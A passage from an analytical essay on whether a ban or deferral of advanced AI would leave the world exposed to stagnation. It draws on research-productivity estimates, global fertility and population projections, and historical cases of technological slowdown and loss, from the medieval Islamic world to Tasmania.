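The notes check the 500-fold estimate by multiplying two others. The population able to contribute to frontier research grew at least 15-fold, and the share of people doing research grew about 30-fold, which makes 450, slightly less than 500. The population estimate compares Europe in 1800 with all countries the World Bank now classes as upper-middle income or richer, and much of the estimated rise in the share of researchers before 1930 rests on a judgment about how much science expanded. The 500-fold estimate is probably the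 right order of magnitude, but not much more precise than that.

A 500-fold fall over 220 years is only about 2.8% a year, a little over half the rate Bloom and colleagues find since the 1930s. Dividing 2.8% by annual growth of 1.7% gives a β of about 1.7. These rough figures suggest that ideas became harder to find at a slower rate over the full period than in the data since 1930.

### The productivity slowdown

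Growth in American total factor productivity slowed after about 1970, picked up briefly during the information technology boom of the late 1990s, and then slowed again. Robert Gordon, the economist who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), considers the revival a blip. Bloom and colleagues report that he expects productivity growth to return, at best, to its lower rates of 1973–1996.

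Other rich countries have done worse. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (Naudé, 2023) reports that growth in Germany's total factor productivity averaged 2.7% a year in the 1960s and slightly less than zero between 2000 and 2010. Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, writes that Italian income per person was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2000. He distinguishes this from an end to technological progress, which he does not expect in the coming decades. Income per person can stop rising because an ageing population works fewer hours, even if each hour's work produces more.

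Some people doubt that the slowdown happened, because GDP misses much of the value of free goods. A Google search, for example, adds to GDP only through advertising, although many people would give up a lot of income before they gave up the internet. MacAskill's notes contain two replies. First, economists who have tried to correct for free goods, including Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills (2017), mostly find that these goods explain only a small part of the slowdown. Second, missing value can explain a slowdown only if statisticians miss more of it now than they used to, and according to the notes, they missed at least as much before 1970, when people were getting telephones, radio, better electric light and running water.

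The second reply is strong when applied to consumers but less so when applied to research. The internet may have helped scientists more than the telephone did, and its full effect on their work may take decades to show up in GDP. If so, current growth figures understate what today's researchers are achieving.

Mismeasurement of growth could explain much of the decline in research productivity, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, true growth today would have to be about 41 times the measured rate, or 41% a year where statisticians report 1%, assuming the early figures are right. Even if true growth were five times the measured rate, research productivity would still have fallen about eightfold.

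### Papers and patents that break with the past

Growth figures measure the effects of research at a distance. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) looked at the research itself, using an index of how far a paper or patent displaces the work it builds on. The index considers every later work that cites either the paper or something in the paper's list of references:

*disruptiveness = (works citing only the paper − works citing both) / all these works*

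If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The score is +1 if all later works cite only the paper, and −1 if they all cite both. A score of −1 suggests that the paper added to existing work without replacing it.

According to Naudé, the study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six large datasets and found that work in every field had become less likely to push science and technology in new directions.

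Missing data can inflate scores on the index. If a database has no references for a paper, no later work can be recorded as citing those references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of +1. If such gaps are more common in older records, average disruptiveness will appear to fall even if science has not changed. Critics have argued that this artefact drives the trend, and the researchers behind the study have replied that the decline persists when they correct for it. Longer reference lists could also lower scores, because they give later authors more predecessors to cite.

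Even a real decline in disruptiveness would be weak evidence that progress has slowed, though better evidence that research has become more incremental. Forty years of steady improvements to the same basic kind of chip could score low on disruptiveness while making chips millions of times denser.

Naudé also cites a 2005 estimate that innovation peaked in 1873 and that humanity had already reached 85% of the economic limit of technology. Nobody can observe that limit, so the estimate is hard to test. Naudé is arguing against people who want rich economies to shrink, and he lists signs of decline without saying much about how reliable each one is.

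### New fields

Discoveries may get harder within a field but become easy again when a new field opens. Physics is the usual example of an old field. Einstein did revolutionary work while employed at a patent office, but the Large Hadron Collider took a quarter of a century and nearly $5 billion to build. In deep learning, a newer field, researchers quickly made cheap and useful discoveries once large language models existed, such as finding that a model reasons better if it first writes out its steps. If new fields keep opening often enough, research productivity could stop falling, or at least fall more slowly.

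The national figures already include the effects of past new fields. Electronics, computing and genetic engineering all grew rapidly after the 1930s, and research productivity still fell. So new fields would have to arrive faster or yield more than before to change the trend.

A study of American patents since 1840, which Naudé summarises, suggests that breakthroughs moved from engineering and manufacturing in the nineteenth century to transport and chemistry in the early twentieth, and then to computing. Over the last three decades there have been few outside the computer industry. If that is right, a ban on advanced AI would slow progress more than AI's small share of current research suggests, because it would restrict work in the field that has produced most of the recent breakthroughs. The effect would be greatest if the ban also covered chips, where β is lowest.

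### Turning ideas into growth

Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, can also fall because people make less use of the ideas they find. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead be getting harder to sell.

This could happen in several ways. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Lindsey emphasises planning and permitting rules, because research can produce a prototype, but a new technology raises incomes only when people build a lot of it. He cites the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device more than 2,000 years old that calculated the positions of the sun and moon. Its makers were remarkably skilled but apparently never thought of making mechanical clocks. Naudé reports that the ratio of new to old firms in the US halved between 1978 and 2011, which would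 matter if new firms are the most willing to try new things.

The case against deferral assumes that stagnation is a danger and that AI would help prevent it. The strength of both premises depends on which explanation is right. If ideas are running short, progress without AI is likely to keep slowing, and machines that can do research would be a great help. If the trouble is mostly in using ideas, better rules and more competition could speed up growth without AI. Automated researchers would also be less valuable, since they would produce more ideas for a society already slow to use them. In that case, both the danger and the benefit are smaller than the 41-fold figure suggests.

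### AI tools that a ban would leave in place

Bloom and colleagues' figures all end by about 2015, before scientists had AlphaFold or capable language models. A ban on more advanced AI would not by itself take these tools away, so researchers in a world that stopped at today's capabilities would be more productive than they would be with the tools of 2015. Projections from the older data may therefore overstate how much progress would slow in that world.

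Bloom and colleagues estimate that the US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. At that rate, tools that doubled what each researcher achieved would meet the need for 13 years, and tools that made researchers ten times as productive would meet it for about 43. These are level effects, like the gains from unused talent, but they would be useful during a deferral of a few decades. Researchers would probably also keep finding new uses for existing systems for years after the ban began.

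The gain from AI is easy to overestimate. A scientist who uses it to write twice as many papers has doubled research productivity only if those papers lead to twice as much progress. Spending on computing for research also counts as research effort, so expensive AI could speed up discovery and still lower measured research productivity. Any lasting gain would also depend on maintaining the hardware. A ban on making advanced chips would eventually affect even the permitted systems, as the machines they run on wore out.

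### How long effort can keep rising

Research effort cannot double every 13 years forever. According to MacAskill's notes, the US spent 3.1% of its GDP on research and development in 2019. If that share could eventually rise to a quarter, it would allow three more doublings, which would take about 39 years at that rate. Even spending all of GDP would allow only about five, over 65 years.

Lindsey infers that, without population growth, progress will eventually cease, because people cannot spend all their time on innovation. He is right that effort per person has a limit, but in Jones's model a constant number of researchers would keep making progress, though ever more slowly. Research productivity would also fall more slowly, because ideas get harder to find only as discoveries accumulate. In the worked example, keeping growth at 2% for 50 years would reduce research productivity by a factor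 of 20, while a constant number of researchers would reduce it by a factor of only four. The historical decline of 5% a year would therefore overstate the decline in a world where research effort has stopped rising.

After 300 years with the same number of researchers, technology would be about 2.7 times its present level and still growing 0.1% a year, which most people would call stagnation.

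## How far world population may fall

The number of researchers may even fall, because people in most rich countries, China and much of Latin America already have too few children to keep their populations steady. How much this matters for a deferral depends on when world population peaks, how fast it falls afterwards and whether anything stops the fall.

### Current birth rates

The world's total fertility rate is 2.3 according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) and 2.2 according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. The replacement rate, which would keep world population constant, is nearer 2.2 than 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries, so the world is at or close to replacement. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, give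 or take a year. The date is uncertain, since even the rate for 2021 could be between 2.09 and 2.38 according to *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, a 2024 study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

India's fertility rate is 2.0 and Europe's is about 1.5 (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024, *Long-term population projections*). China's is about 0.9. South Korea's has risen for two years in a row, but only to about 0.8 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Some middle-income countries now have lower rates than the United States, where the rate is about 1.57. Colombia's was 1.06, according to Fernández-Villaverde's figures (cited in Pielke, 2025, *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*). Sub-Saharan Africa is the main exception, at 4.3 in 2021.

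### The main projections

The UN's current projection is in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship report. IHME's last full population forecast, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020), projects an earlier and lower peak. Its figures below come from a summary by the NHS, the British health service. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) projects an even earlier peak. Its path is close to the UN's low variant, which Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes.

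| Projection | Peak population | Peak year | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, central | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 | close to the UN's low variant |
| UN, low variant | 8.9 billion | 2053 | 7.0 billion |

The main disagreement is about what happens in countries where fertility is already low. The UN's central projection assumes that fertility there will partly recover. IHME doesn't assume this, and instead forecasts how many children each generation of women will have by age 50. In 2020 it based this forecast on women's education and access to contraception, and projected a world fertility rate of 1.66 in 2100. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories* added child mortality and population density to the model and lowered the figure to 1.59,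 with a range from 1.25 to 1.96. It projects that only six countries will be above replacement by then. IHME's 2020 population projections are therefore probably too high by its own newer forecast.

### The case that the official figures are too high

Fernández-Villaverde's best evidence comes from a comparison he and Norrick made between the UN's projections and registered births in 37 countries. According to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), each country has more than a million people and a registration system that the UN considers at least 90% complete. Together, the countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The shortfall was proportionally much larger in South Korea, where, according to Thompson, UN demographers predicted 350,000 births for 2023 and the country had 230,000.

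He and Norrick also fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a worldwide trend from trends specific to each country. The country trends are downward in 219 of them and have not levelled off in any. The steepest falls are now among poorer and less educated women in low- and middle-income countries. Earlier projections had relied on these women's larger families to keep the average up.

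Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in behaviour can have a large effect on the average number of children per woman. In the paper's example, 15 women in a hundred have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and five have four, for an average of 1.8. If 26 now have none, 23 have one and nobody has four, the average can drop to 1.3, although about three-quarters of the women have as many children as before. At that rate, a country's population shrinks by more than a third each generation.

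In the interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde adds that the UN is slow to revise its figures because it spent decades warning of a population bomb. He may be right, but the birth counts are better evidence, though they too have limits. Few countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where the UN expects most of the remaining growth, have near-complete birth registration, so the 37 countries can't be used to tell whether the UN's African figures are also too high. In China, often cited as the clearest case, Wood Mackenzie reports 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, about 40% of the way from the UN's central projection of 6.2 to its low variant of 4.7. A population peak in the 2060s or 2070s, between those of the two UN variants, fits that evidence at least as well as a peak in the 2050s.

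The UN's two variants differ by 3.2 billion people in 2100, although Fernández-Villaverde calls his dispute with the UN a matter of the second decimal place.

### After the peak

If women everywhere had 1.5 children, each generation would be 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71, times the size of the last. Starting from ten billion people, simple arithmetic gives

*10 billion × 0.714⁷ ≈ 0.95 billion*

so world population would drop below one billion in seven generations, or roughly two centuries. At 1.8 children, the same fall would take 15 generations, and at 1.2 a little over four.

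Real populations take longer to start shrinking. A couple with one child have not replaced themselves, but while the child's grandparents are alive, the family is still larger than it was before the birth. Demographers call this momentum, and Fernández-Villaverde compares it to an oil tanker that takes a long time to turn.

Spears and colleagues allow for momentum by following each age group separately. They use the UN's central projection up to 2100, and then move fertility in every country by 3% every five years until it reaches a chosen level. They also let life expectancy rise to 100. If fertility settles at 1.2, as in East Asia today, world population falls to one billion in 2340 and to half a billion by 2380. The fall to one billion takes well over two centuries from the peak, even though 1.2 is much lower than the 1.5 in the simple calculation, so two centuries is about the shortest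 time a fall at 1.5 could plausibly take.

*After the Spike* (2025), by the University of Texas at Austin economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, takes its title from the shape of world population on a chart of human history. If fertility stays low, the population will have been above two billion for only about 400 years, which appears on the chart as a narrow spike. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in some projections only 26 billion more ever would be, which means four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

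If fertility recovers, the size at which world population eventually settles depends heavily on when the recovery starts. Spears and colleagues find that a return to replacement fertility beginning in 2125 would stabilise the population at about eight billion, while one beginning in 2175 would stabilise it at two to four billion. Fertility would recover to the same level in both cases, but the later recovery would start with far fewer potential parents.

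With fertility at 1.2, the population would also age, until there were about three people over 65 for every two of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. The number of researchers would then fall faster than the population, unless people worked much longer, which they might if they lived to 100.

Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, raise the more extreme danger that humanity could become so small that it died out from a threat a larger population would survive. This is a concern for the very long run. The world had roughly one billion people in 1800, and nobody thinks humanity was close to extinction then. Spears and colleagues say their method was not designed for very small populations.

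### Whether births would recover

Part of the recent fall in fertility may be temporary. The total fertility rate is based on births in a single year, so it drops when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have just as many. Demographers therefore also look at cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, but the final figure isn't known until those women are about 50.

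*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that cohort fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low. Using annual rates, the IHME study found 47 countries and territories where fertility rose in at least one year after reaching a low point below replacement, but only three got back above replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound as postponed births arrive, but little more (conclusion reposted in Sawyer, 2026, *New Paper*). They guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

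This evidence is good for the next few decades but much weaker for the next two centuries, since few countries have had low fertility for more than about fifty years. Spears and colleagues cite an estimated 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250, but no one has a record of forecasting birth rates that far ahead. Fernández-Villaverde, who wrote his 2001 dissertation on why fertility would fall, says he would have guessed then that Colombia's fertility rate in 2026 would be about 1.7 or 1.8, but he now puts it at 1.1.

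A spontaneous recovery is doubtful because nothing obvious would cause one. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises and firms make more of it, but no similar mechanism rewards parents when a country runs short of children. Spears and colleagues mention a possible "low fertility trap", in which people who grow up among small families come to think of them as normal, and housing, careers and public services adapt to small families.

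Governments have tried to raise births, with modest results. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion (about US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate had already fallen from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025. Incentives did not stop the decline, though the rate might have fallen further without them. Geruso and Spears explain how a policy can look more successful than it is. A baby bonus may persuade a woman to have at 29 the child she would have had at 32. Births rise this year and fall three years later, and the size of her family stays the same.

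IHME's more hopeful scenario assumes that support such as subsidised childcare and longer parental leave raises fertility by 0.2 children per woman, and that the effect lasts for the rest of the century. IHME bases the figure on past increases that coincided with such policies. An increase of this size would slow the decline but not stop it. At 1.7 children per woman instead of 1.5, a fall from ten billion people to one billion would take 11 generations instead of seven (our calculation), giving governments more than an extra century to find more effective policies.

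### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

Some communities have never stopped growing. Robin Hanson expects innovation to stand still for centuries, until insular groups with many children become numerous enough to make world population grow again. His examples are the Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, and ultra-Orthodox Jews.

There are roughly 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles about every 20 years. Israel has around 1.4 million ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose number grows by about 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years. A group of 400,000 must double 11.3 times to reach a billion, which takes about 225 years at 20 years per doubling.

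This calculation assumes that the group keeps both its birth rate and its children. Leaving aside converts, its growth depends on the product of the two:

*growth per generation = children per woman × share who stay / 2.1*

If women in a group have six children each and 85% of those children stay in the group, roughly the Amish pattern, each generation is 2.4 times as large as the last. William MacAskill worries that a global culture might absorb such groups before they become large. If it did so only by drawing people away, and women still had six children each, about two-thirds of each generation would have to leave before the group stopped growing.

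Falling birth rates inside the group are a greater threat. If women have three children each on average and 85% of those children stay in the group, its population takes almost a century to double, and a group of 400,000 needs more than a thousand years to reach a billion. At the same retention rate, the group shrinks if women average fewer than about 2.5 children.

Past declines give some reason to expect such a fall. The Hutterites, another communal Christian group in North America, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and now have roughly half as many, or fewer. Catholic Quebec fell from about four to below two in less than twenty years. Whole countries can change as fast. Fernández-Villaverde recalls Guatemala's rate as about 3.9 in 2006 or 2007 and puts it at 1.8 or 1.9 today. The Amish and ultra-Orthodox have resisted the decline better than most, perhaps because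 they run their own schools and restrict contact with outside media. But a community of hundreds of millions could not live as a small minority does, buying land from its neighbours and relying on them for hospitals and defence. Two centuries of unchanged growth is possible, but I would not treat it as the default.

A more general version of Hanson's argument does not depend on closed communities. If people who want large families pass on that wish, through their genes or their upbringing, each generation will contain more such people than the last, and average fertility should eventually rise again. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) reply in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that inheritance alone does not guarantee this. Suppose, for example, that some couples have 2.4 children on average, the rest have 1.4, and 80% of the children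 in large families grow up to have large families themselves. Each high-fertility couple then has an average of 1.92 children who go on to have large families (2.4 × 0.8), which is too few to replace the group unless enough people from smaller families join it. The group's share of the population rises for a while, but the total population can keep shrinking.

So selection restores population growth only if some group has enough children, retains enough of them as members, and does both for many generations. With so many different groups, at least one may well do this. That makes a permanent decline less likely than the projections imply, but it gives little indication of whether growth would return in two centuries or ten.

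More people would not necessarily mean more research. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and many ultra-Orthodox men spend years studying religious texts instead of science. These communities might take up research if they became the majority. But long education and professional careers are associated with small families almost everywhere else, so a community that adopted them might lose the high birth rate that made it large.

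### Population and the length of a deferral

The table combines the two trends. For the rest of the world, it uses the UN's low variant up to 2100, then assumes 1.5 children per woman and 30-year generations. The other column shows a group of 400,000 in 2025 that doubles every 20 years. All the group's figures, and those for the rest of the world after 2100, are simple arithmetic.

| Year | Rest of the world | High-fertility group |
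|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | 0.4 million |
| 2100 | 7.0 billion | 5 million |
| 2125 | 5.3 billion | 13 million |
| 2175 | 3.0 billion | 72 million |
| 2225 | 1.7 billion | 410 million |
| 2275 | 1.0 billion | 2.3 billion |

World population would still be growing at the end of a deferral of a few years, and would be near its peak at the end of one lasting several decades. But where people live is changing. China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and most of Europe, which do a large share of the world's research, are already past their population peaks. By 2100 more than half of all babies will probably be born in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. If a deferral lasts decades, the supply of researchers therefore depends less on world population than on how many children in Africa and India get a good scientific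 education.

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the world would have about as many people after a century as it had in 1990. That is a serious loss of potential researchers compared with today, but still several times the population that produced the steam engine, electricity and antibiotics. The fall would become severe in the second century, with population reaching its lowest point, about 2.1 billion, around 2230. It would pass today's level again around 2310.

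The high-fertility group makes almost no difference to any deferral shorter than about 150 years. Starting with six times as many people, roughly the Amish and the world's ultra-Orthodox combined, would bring its growth forward by only 52 years. The doubling time matters much more. If it were 40 years instead of 20, the group would take about 450 years to reach a billion.

Most of this would happen with or without a ban on AI. A ban would mainly rule out machines that could do the work of the missing researchers and carers. AI might also affect birth rates, but nobody knows in which direction. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick list it among the factors that could overturn their forecast, while some of the people Thompson quotes blame technology, including AI, for the fall in births. Fernández-Villaverde expects AI and robots to help pay for pensions, but not to replace the village pub that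 closes when too few customers remain.

Three centuries into a deferral, the people deciding whether to resume AI development could be very different from those who stopped it. If Hanson is right, most of them would descend from communities wary of outside culture and, in the case of the Amish, of new technology. They might see no reason to lift the ban.

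## Historical cases of stalled and lost technology

The best evidence on how a stalled society resumes progress comes from history. Models and projections can suggest that progress will slow, but they give little idea of how it restarts. Four cases come up often: the medieval Islamic world, China after the Song dynasty, the western Roman Empire and Aboriginal Tasmania. For each, it helps to ask what stopped, for how long, why, and what ended the stall.

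### Science in the medieval Islamic world

For several centuries, scholars in Islamic societies led the world in mathematics, medicine, optics and astronomy. The historian Ahmad Dallal, quoted in the Vatican Observatory's *Islam, Science, and the Challenge of History*, writes that no civilization before modern times had as many scientists or produced as many scientific books. Muslim-majority countries now produce a disproportionately small share of the world's science. Historians disagree about when Islamic societies lost their lead, and some deny that it happened in the Middle Ages.

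In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, Eric Chaney (2016) tried to measure the decline by counting books in Harvard's libraries. Among books by writers with Islamic-sounding names, the share on scientific subjects was about 10% for writers who died between 800 and 1100, 5% for those who died in the twelfth century, and 2% by 1700. A statistical search for a break in the series placed it in 1048, with a 95% confidence interval from 966 to 1149.

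Harvard's collection is not a random sample, and it could show a decline that never happened if Western scholars assumed that Islamic science died early and so ignored later work. Chaney calculates that this bias could explain the whole drop only if the collection overrepresented early science by a factor of 2.5, though he trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

In a paper with the same title seven years later, Chaney (2023) counted authors instead. He combined modern library catalogues with biographical dictionaries. People in the Islamic world compiled many of these dictionaries centuries ago, before any modern Western bias. The numbers of scientists in the table are calculated from his percentages. A madrasa was a college that mainly taught Islamic law.

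| Century of death | Authors | Scientists, share | Scientists, number | Linked to a madrasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 2,861 | 3.5% | 100 | 0.0% |
| 900s | 5,282 | 4.0% | 210 | 0.2% |
| 1000s | 6,540 | 3.0% | 190 | 0.3% |
| 1100s | 5,242 | 2.7% | 140 | 1.6% |
| 1200s | 5,437 | 3.0% | 160 | 2.9% |
| 1300s | 3,727 | 2.0% | 75 | 7.8% |
| 1400s | 2,799 | 1.4% | 40 | 7.2% |

The number of scientists also fell, by about four-fifths between the 900s and the 1400s, so science's share did not fall just because people wrote more about other things. The Christian conquest of Islamic Spain accounts for some of the decrease. The fall was uneven, and much of it came after 1300. When Chaney repeats the analysis with books instead of authors, the drop becomes statistically significant only in the fourteenth century. There is therefore good evidence of a decline, but weaker evidence that it began in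 the eleventh century.

The date of the decline helps to identify its cause. Chaney blames the growing political power of conservative religious scholars from the eleventh century onwards. As madrasas spread, a talented young man could earn a better living from religious law than from science. Both the madrasas and the decline spread from east to west. In the east, the share of scientists fell from 5.0% before 1000 to 3.5% in the eleventh century, while in Spain and North Africa there was no lasting fall until the fifteenth. Chaney concludes that the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century can't have started the decline. But in his figures the eastern share barely changed between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries, then dropped to 2.5% in the fourteenth, after the Mongols had sacked Baghdad. The Mongols may well have caused this second fall, and Chaney accepts that they could have made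 matters worse.

The political scientist Ahmet Kuru gives a similar account but assigns merchants a larger role. According to Jared Rubin's 2020 review of Kuru's *Islam, Authoritarianism, and Underdevelopment*, merchants had funded philosophers and independent religious scholars, which gave them political influence. From the eleventh century, rulers began paying soldiers with rights to tax land, so they needed merchants less. They turned to religious scholars for legitimacy, and philosophers and scientists lost their patrons. Oasis' *The historical roots of the crisis in Islamic civilization* describes the same change as a shift from a trade-based economy to a land-based one.

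Rubin thinks Kuru is largely right, but complains that he never explains why this alliance between clerics and rulers survived until the twentieth century. Medieval Europe had similar alliances, and they broke up. For anyone worried about a future stagnation, this is the most important gap in the account, because it concerns what keeps a society stuck once it has slowed down. (Mancur Olson's theory of institutional sclerosis is one attempt at an answer.)

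Other historians date the decline much later. George Saliba, a historian of astronomy, puts it in the later sixteenth century, according to Michael Shank's 2009 review of *Islamic Science and the Making of the European Renaissance*. Saliba argues that the discovery of the New World moved trade away from the Islamic world and made Europe rich enough to pay for scientific academies. Jamil Ragep's *When did Islamic science die (and who cares)?* (2008) lists discoveries from the centuries when science was supposedly dead. One scholar found that blood passes from the heart to the lungs and back, and others calculated the sine of one degree to many decimal places. The Mongol ruler Hulagu commissioned the observatory at Maragha, where astronomers reworked Ptolemy's models of the planets. Ragep says historians have studied less than 5% of the available material.

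Shank doubts that astronomy can stand for science as a whole. The theologian al-Ghazali, whom many people blame for the decline, accepted astronomy but was suspicious of natural philosophy, so astronomy could have flourished while natural philosophy suffered. Commentaries on earlier books rose from under 10% of works before 1000 to over 30% in the fifteenth century, which Chaney counts as a sign of decline. Saliba replies that scholars published new ideas in commentaries, and Shank agrees, comparing them to specialist journals.

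Chaney and the revisionists can both be right, since a shrinking number of scientists may still include some brilliant ones. But if Ragep's examples are sound, considerable progress continued for centuries after 1100, and "slowdown" fits better than "stagnation". Renewal came largely from abroad. According to Routledge's description of a history of the subject, science began returning from the West to the Arabic-speaking world in the late nineteenth century. The slowdown therefore lasted about 800 years if it began around 1050, but less than 300 if Saliba is right.

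### Song China and the Roman West

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese printers experimented with movable type, sailors steered by magnetic compass and armies used gunpowder. The historian Robert Hartwell used tax records to estimate that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, roughly nine times as much as in 806. The historian Donald Wagner has criticised this method.

No collapse followed. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) estimate that income per person fluctuated at a fairly high level under the Song and the later Ming dynasty, then fell under the Qing, who took power in 1644. The population meanwhile grew to several times its Song size, so the economy kept expanding even though people did not get richer. Historians disagree about when this left China behind Europe. The California School, which includes Kenneth Pomeranz and Jack Goldstone, argues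 that Chinese living standards were comparable to Europe's until about 1800. Broadberry, Guan and Li think even the richest part of China was behind by 1700.

Mark Elvin's 1973 explanation is that Chinese farming had become so efficient, and labour so cheap, that labour-saving machines brought little profit. Jared Diamond stresses China's political unity. China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, then the court ended the voyages. Since one government ruled the whole country, no rival Chinese ruler could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could look for another sponsor after Portugal turned him down. Sustained growth came to China only after it adopted foreign machinery and science in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, often under military pressure.

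Output fell in the western Roman Empire. Roman smelters released lead that settled in Greenland's ice, and Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018) used it to trace the empire's mining year by year. Emissions were high in the first and second centuries, dropped at about the time of the Antonine Plague of 165, and stayed much lower until the mid-eighth century. Dated shipwrecks in the Mediterranean also become rarer after the second century. Neither indicator measures technology directly. Lead emissions depended on how much silver the state wanted for coins, and wrecks are easier to find when the cargo was in clay jars, which merchants partly replaced with wooden barrels.

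Household goods are good evidence that skills were lost after the western Roman Empire fell. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how good pottery and tiled roofs became rare across much of the West, and how potters in Britain stopped using the wheel for nearly 300 years. Historians who follow Peter Brown see a slower and less destructive transformation, in which religion and art changed more than they declined. Their view fits Britain much less well than the eastern half of the empire, which survived for another thousand years.

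Western Europe recovered partly through its own inventions, such as better ploughs and harnesses, and partly through neighbours who had kept the skills and knowledge it had lost. Potters on the continent never stopped using the potter's wheel, and in the twelfth century scholars translated Greek and Arabic science into Latin, much of it from the Islamic libraries that Chaney and Ragep write about.

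### Efflorescences

Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, calls bursts of growth like the one in Song China "efflorescences". In an efflorescence, population, output and often culture rise together for some generations, and then growth fades. He counts the Dutch Golden Age and the early Qing period among them. On this view, growth happened many times before industrialization, and the change after 1800 was that it continued.

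Goldstone credits Britain's combination of engines that ran on fossil fuel, experimental science used to solve practical problems, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He thinks this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. His later essay *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) stresses the breadth of British innovation between 1700 and 1900. It covered energy, materials, transport, industrial processes and even the organization of government, so growth did not depend on one industry.

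If Goldstone is right, earlier bursts of growth faded because they lacked things that almost every country now has. A modern stagnation would then need different causes, such as too few researchers, and the older cases would be a poor guide to how it would begin or how long it would last. Modern growth could still be an unusually long efflorescence, since two centuries is not long by the standards of Chinese history, and falling research productivity might be how it fades.

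### The loss of tools in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Henrich counted about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds. Older layers at Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and many fish bones, but both disappear between about 4,000 and 3,500 years ago.

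In a 2004 paper, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost these skills because there were too few people to keep them up. His model has four steps:

1. Each of *N* people has some level of skill at a task, such as making a bone point.
2. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person.
3. Copies are usually worse than the original, by an amount α. They also vary, by an amount β, so now and then a lucky or gifted learner does better than the teacher.
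4. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and that person is the model for the generation after.

With a suitable distribution of copying errors, average skill changes in each generation by

*−α + β · (0.577 + ln N)*

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires a population larger than

*N\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)*

Harder skills have a higher α/β. The calculated minimum population needed to keep a skill going is about 620 at a ratio of 7 and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9. An island of 4,000 people would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even if nobody became less intelligent or chose to give it up.

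Archaeologists have offered other explanations for the missing tools and practices. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and wallabies gave them more food for less work. They may have used bone points mainly to sew warm clothing, which they needed less after the Ice Age. Some tools may have spread on the mainland only after the rising sea had cut Tasmania off, so Tasmanians never had them. The timing also fits Henrich's explanation poorly, since Tasmanians kept using bone tools for some 8,000 years after the island was cut off. A very slow decline could explain the delay, but so could a change in diet unrelated to isolation.

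The theoretical objections concern step 2. Dwight Read, in a 2006 reply, doubted that people copy the best toolmaker in a whole population and argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) showed that the effect of population size can weaken or vanish if people learn from their parents instead. Evidence from other societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, but studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often found no such link.

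Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his formula gives little reason to expect a similar loss of technology from a shrinking world population. In the formula, the hardest skill that people can sustain rises only with the logarithm of population, so a fall from eight billion people to one billion would lower it by about 9%. The size of each group of specialists matters more today. Few people know how to make the most advanced computer chips, and a ban could disperse them within a few years.

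### Contact and competition between societies

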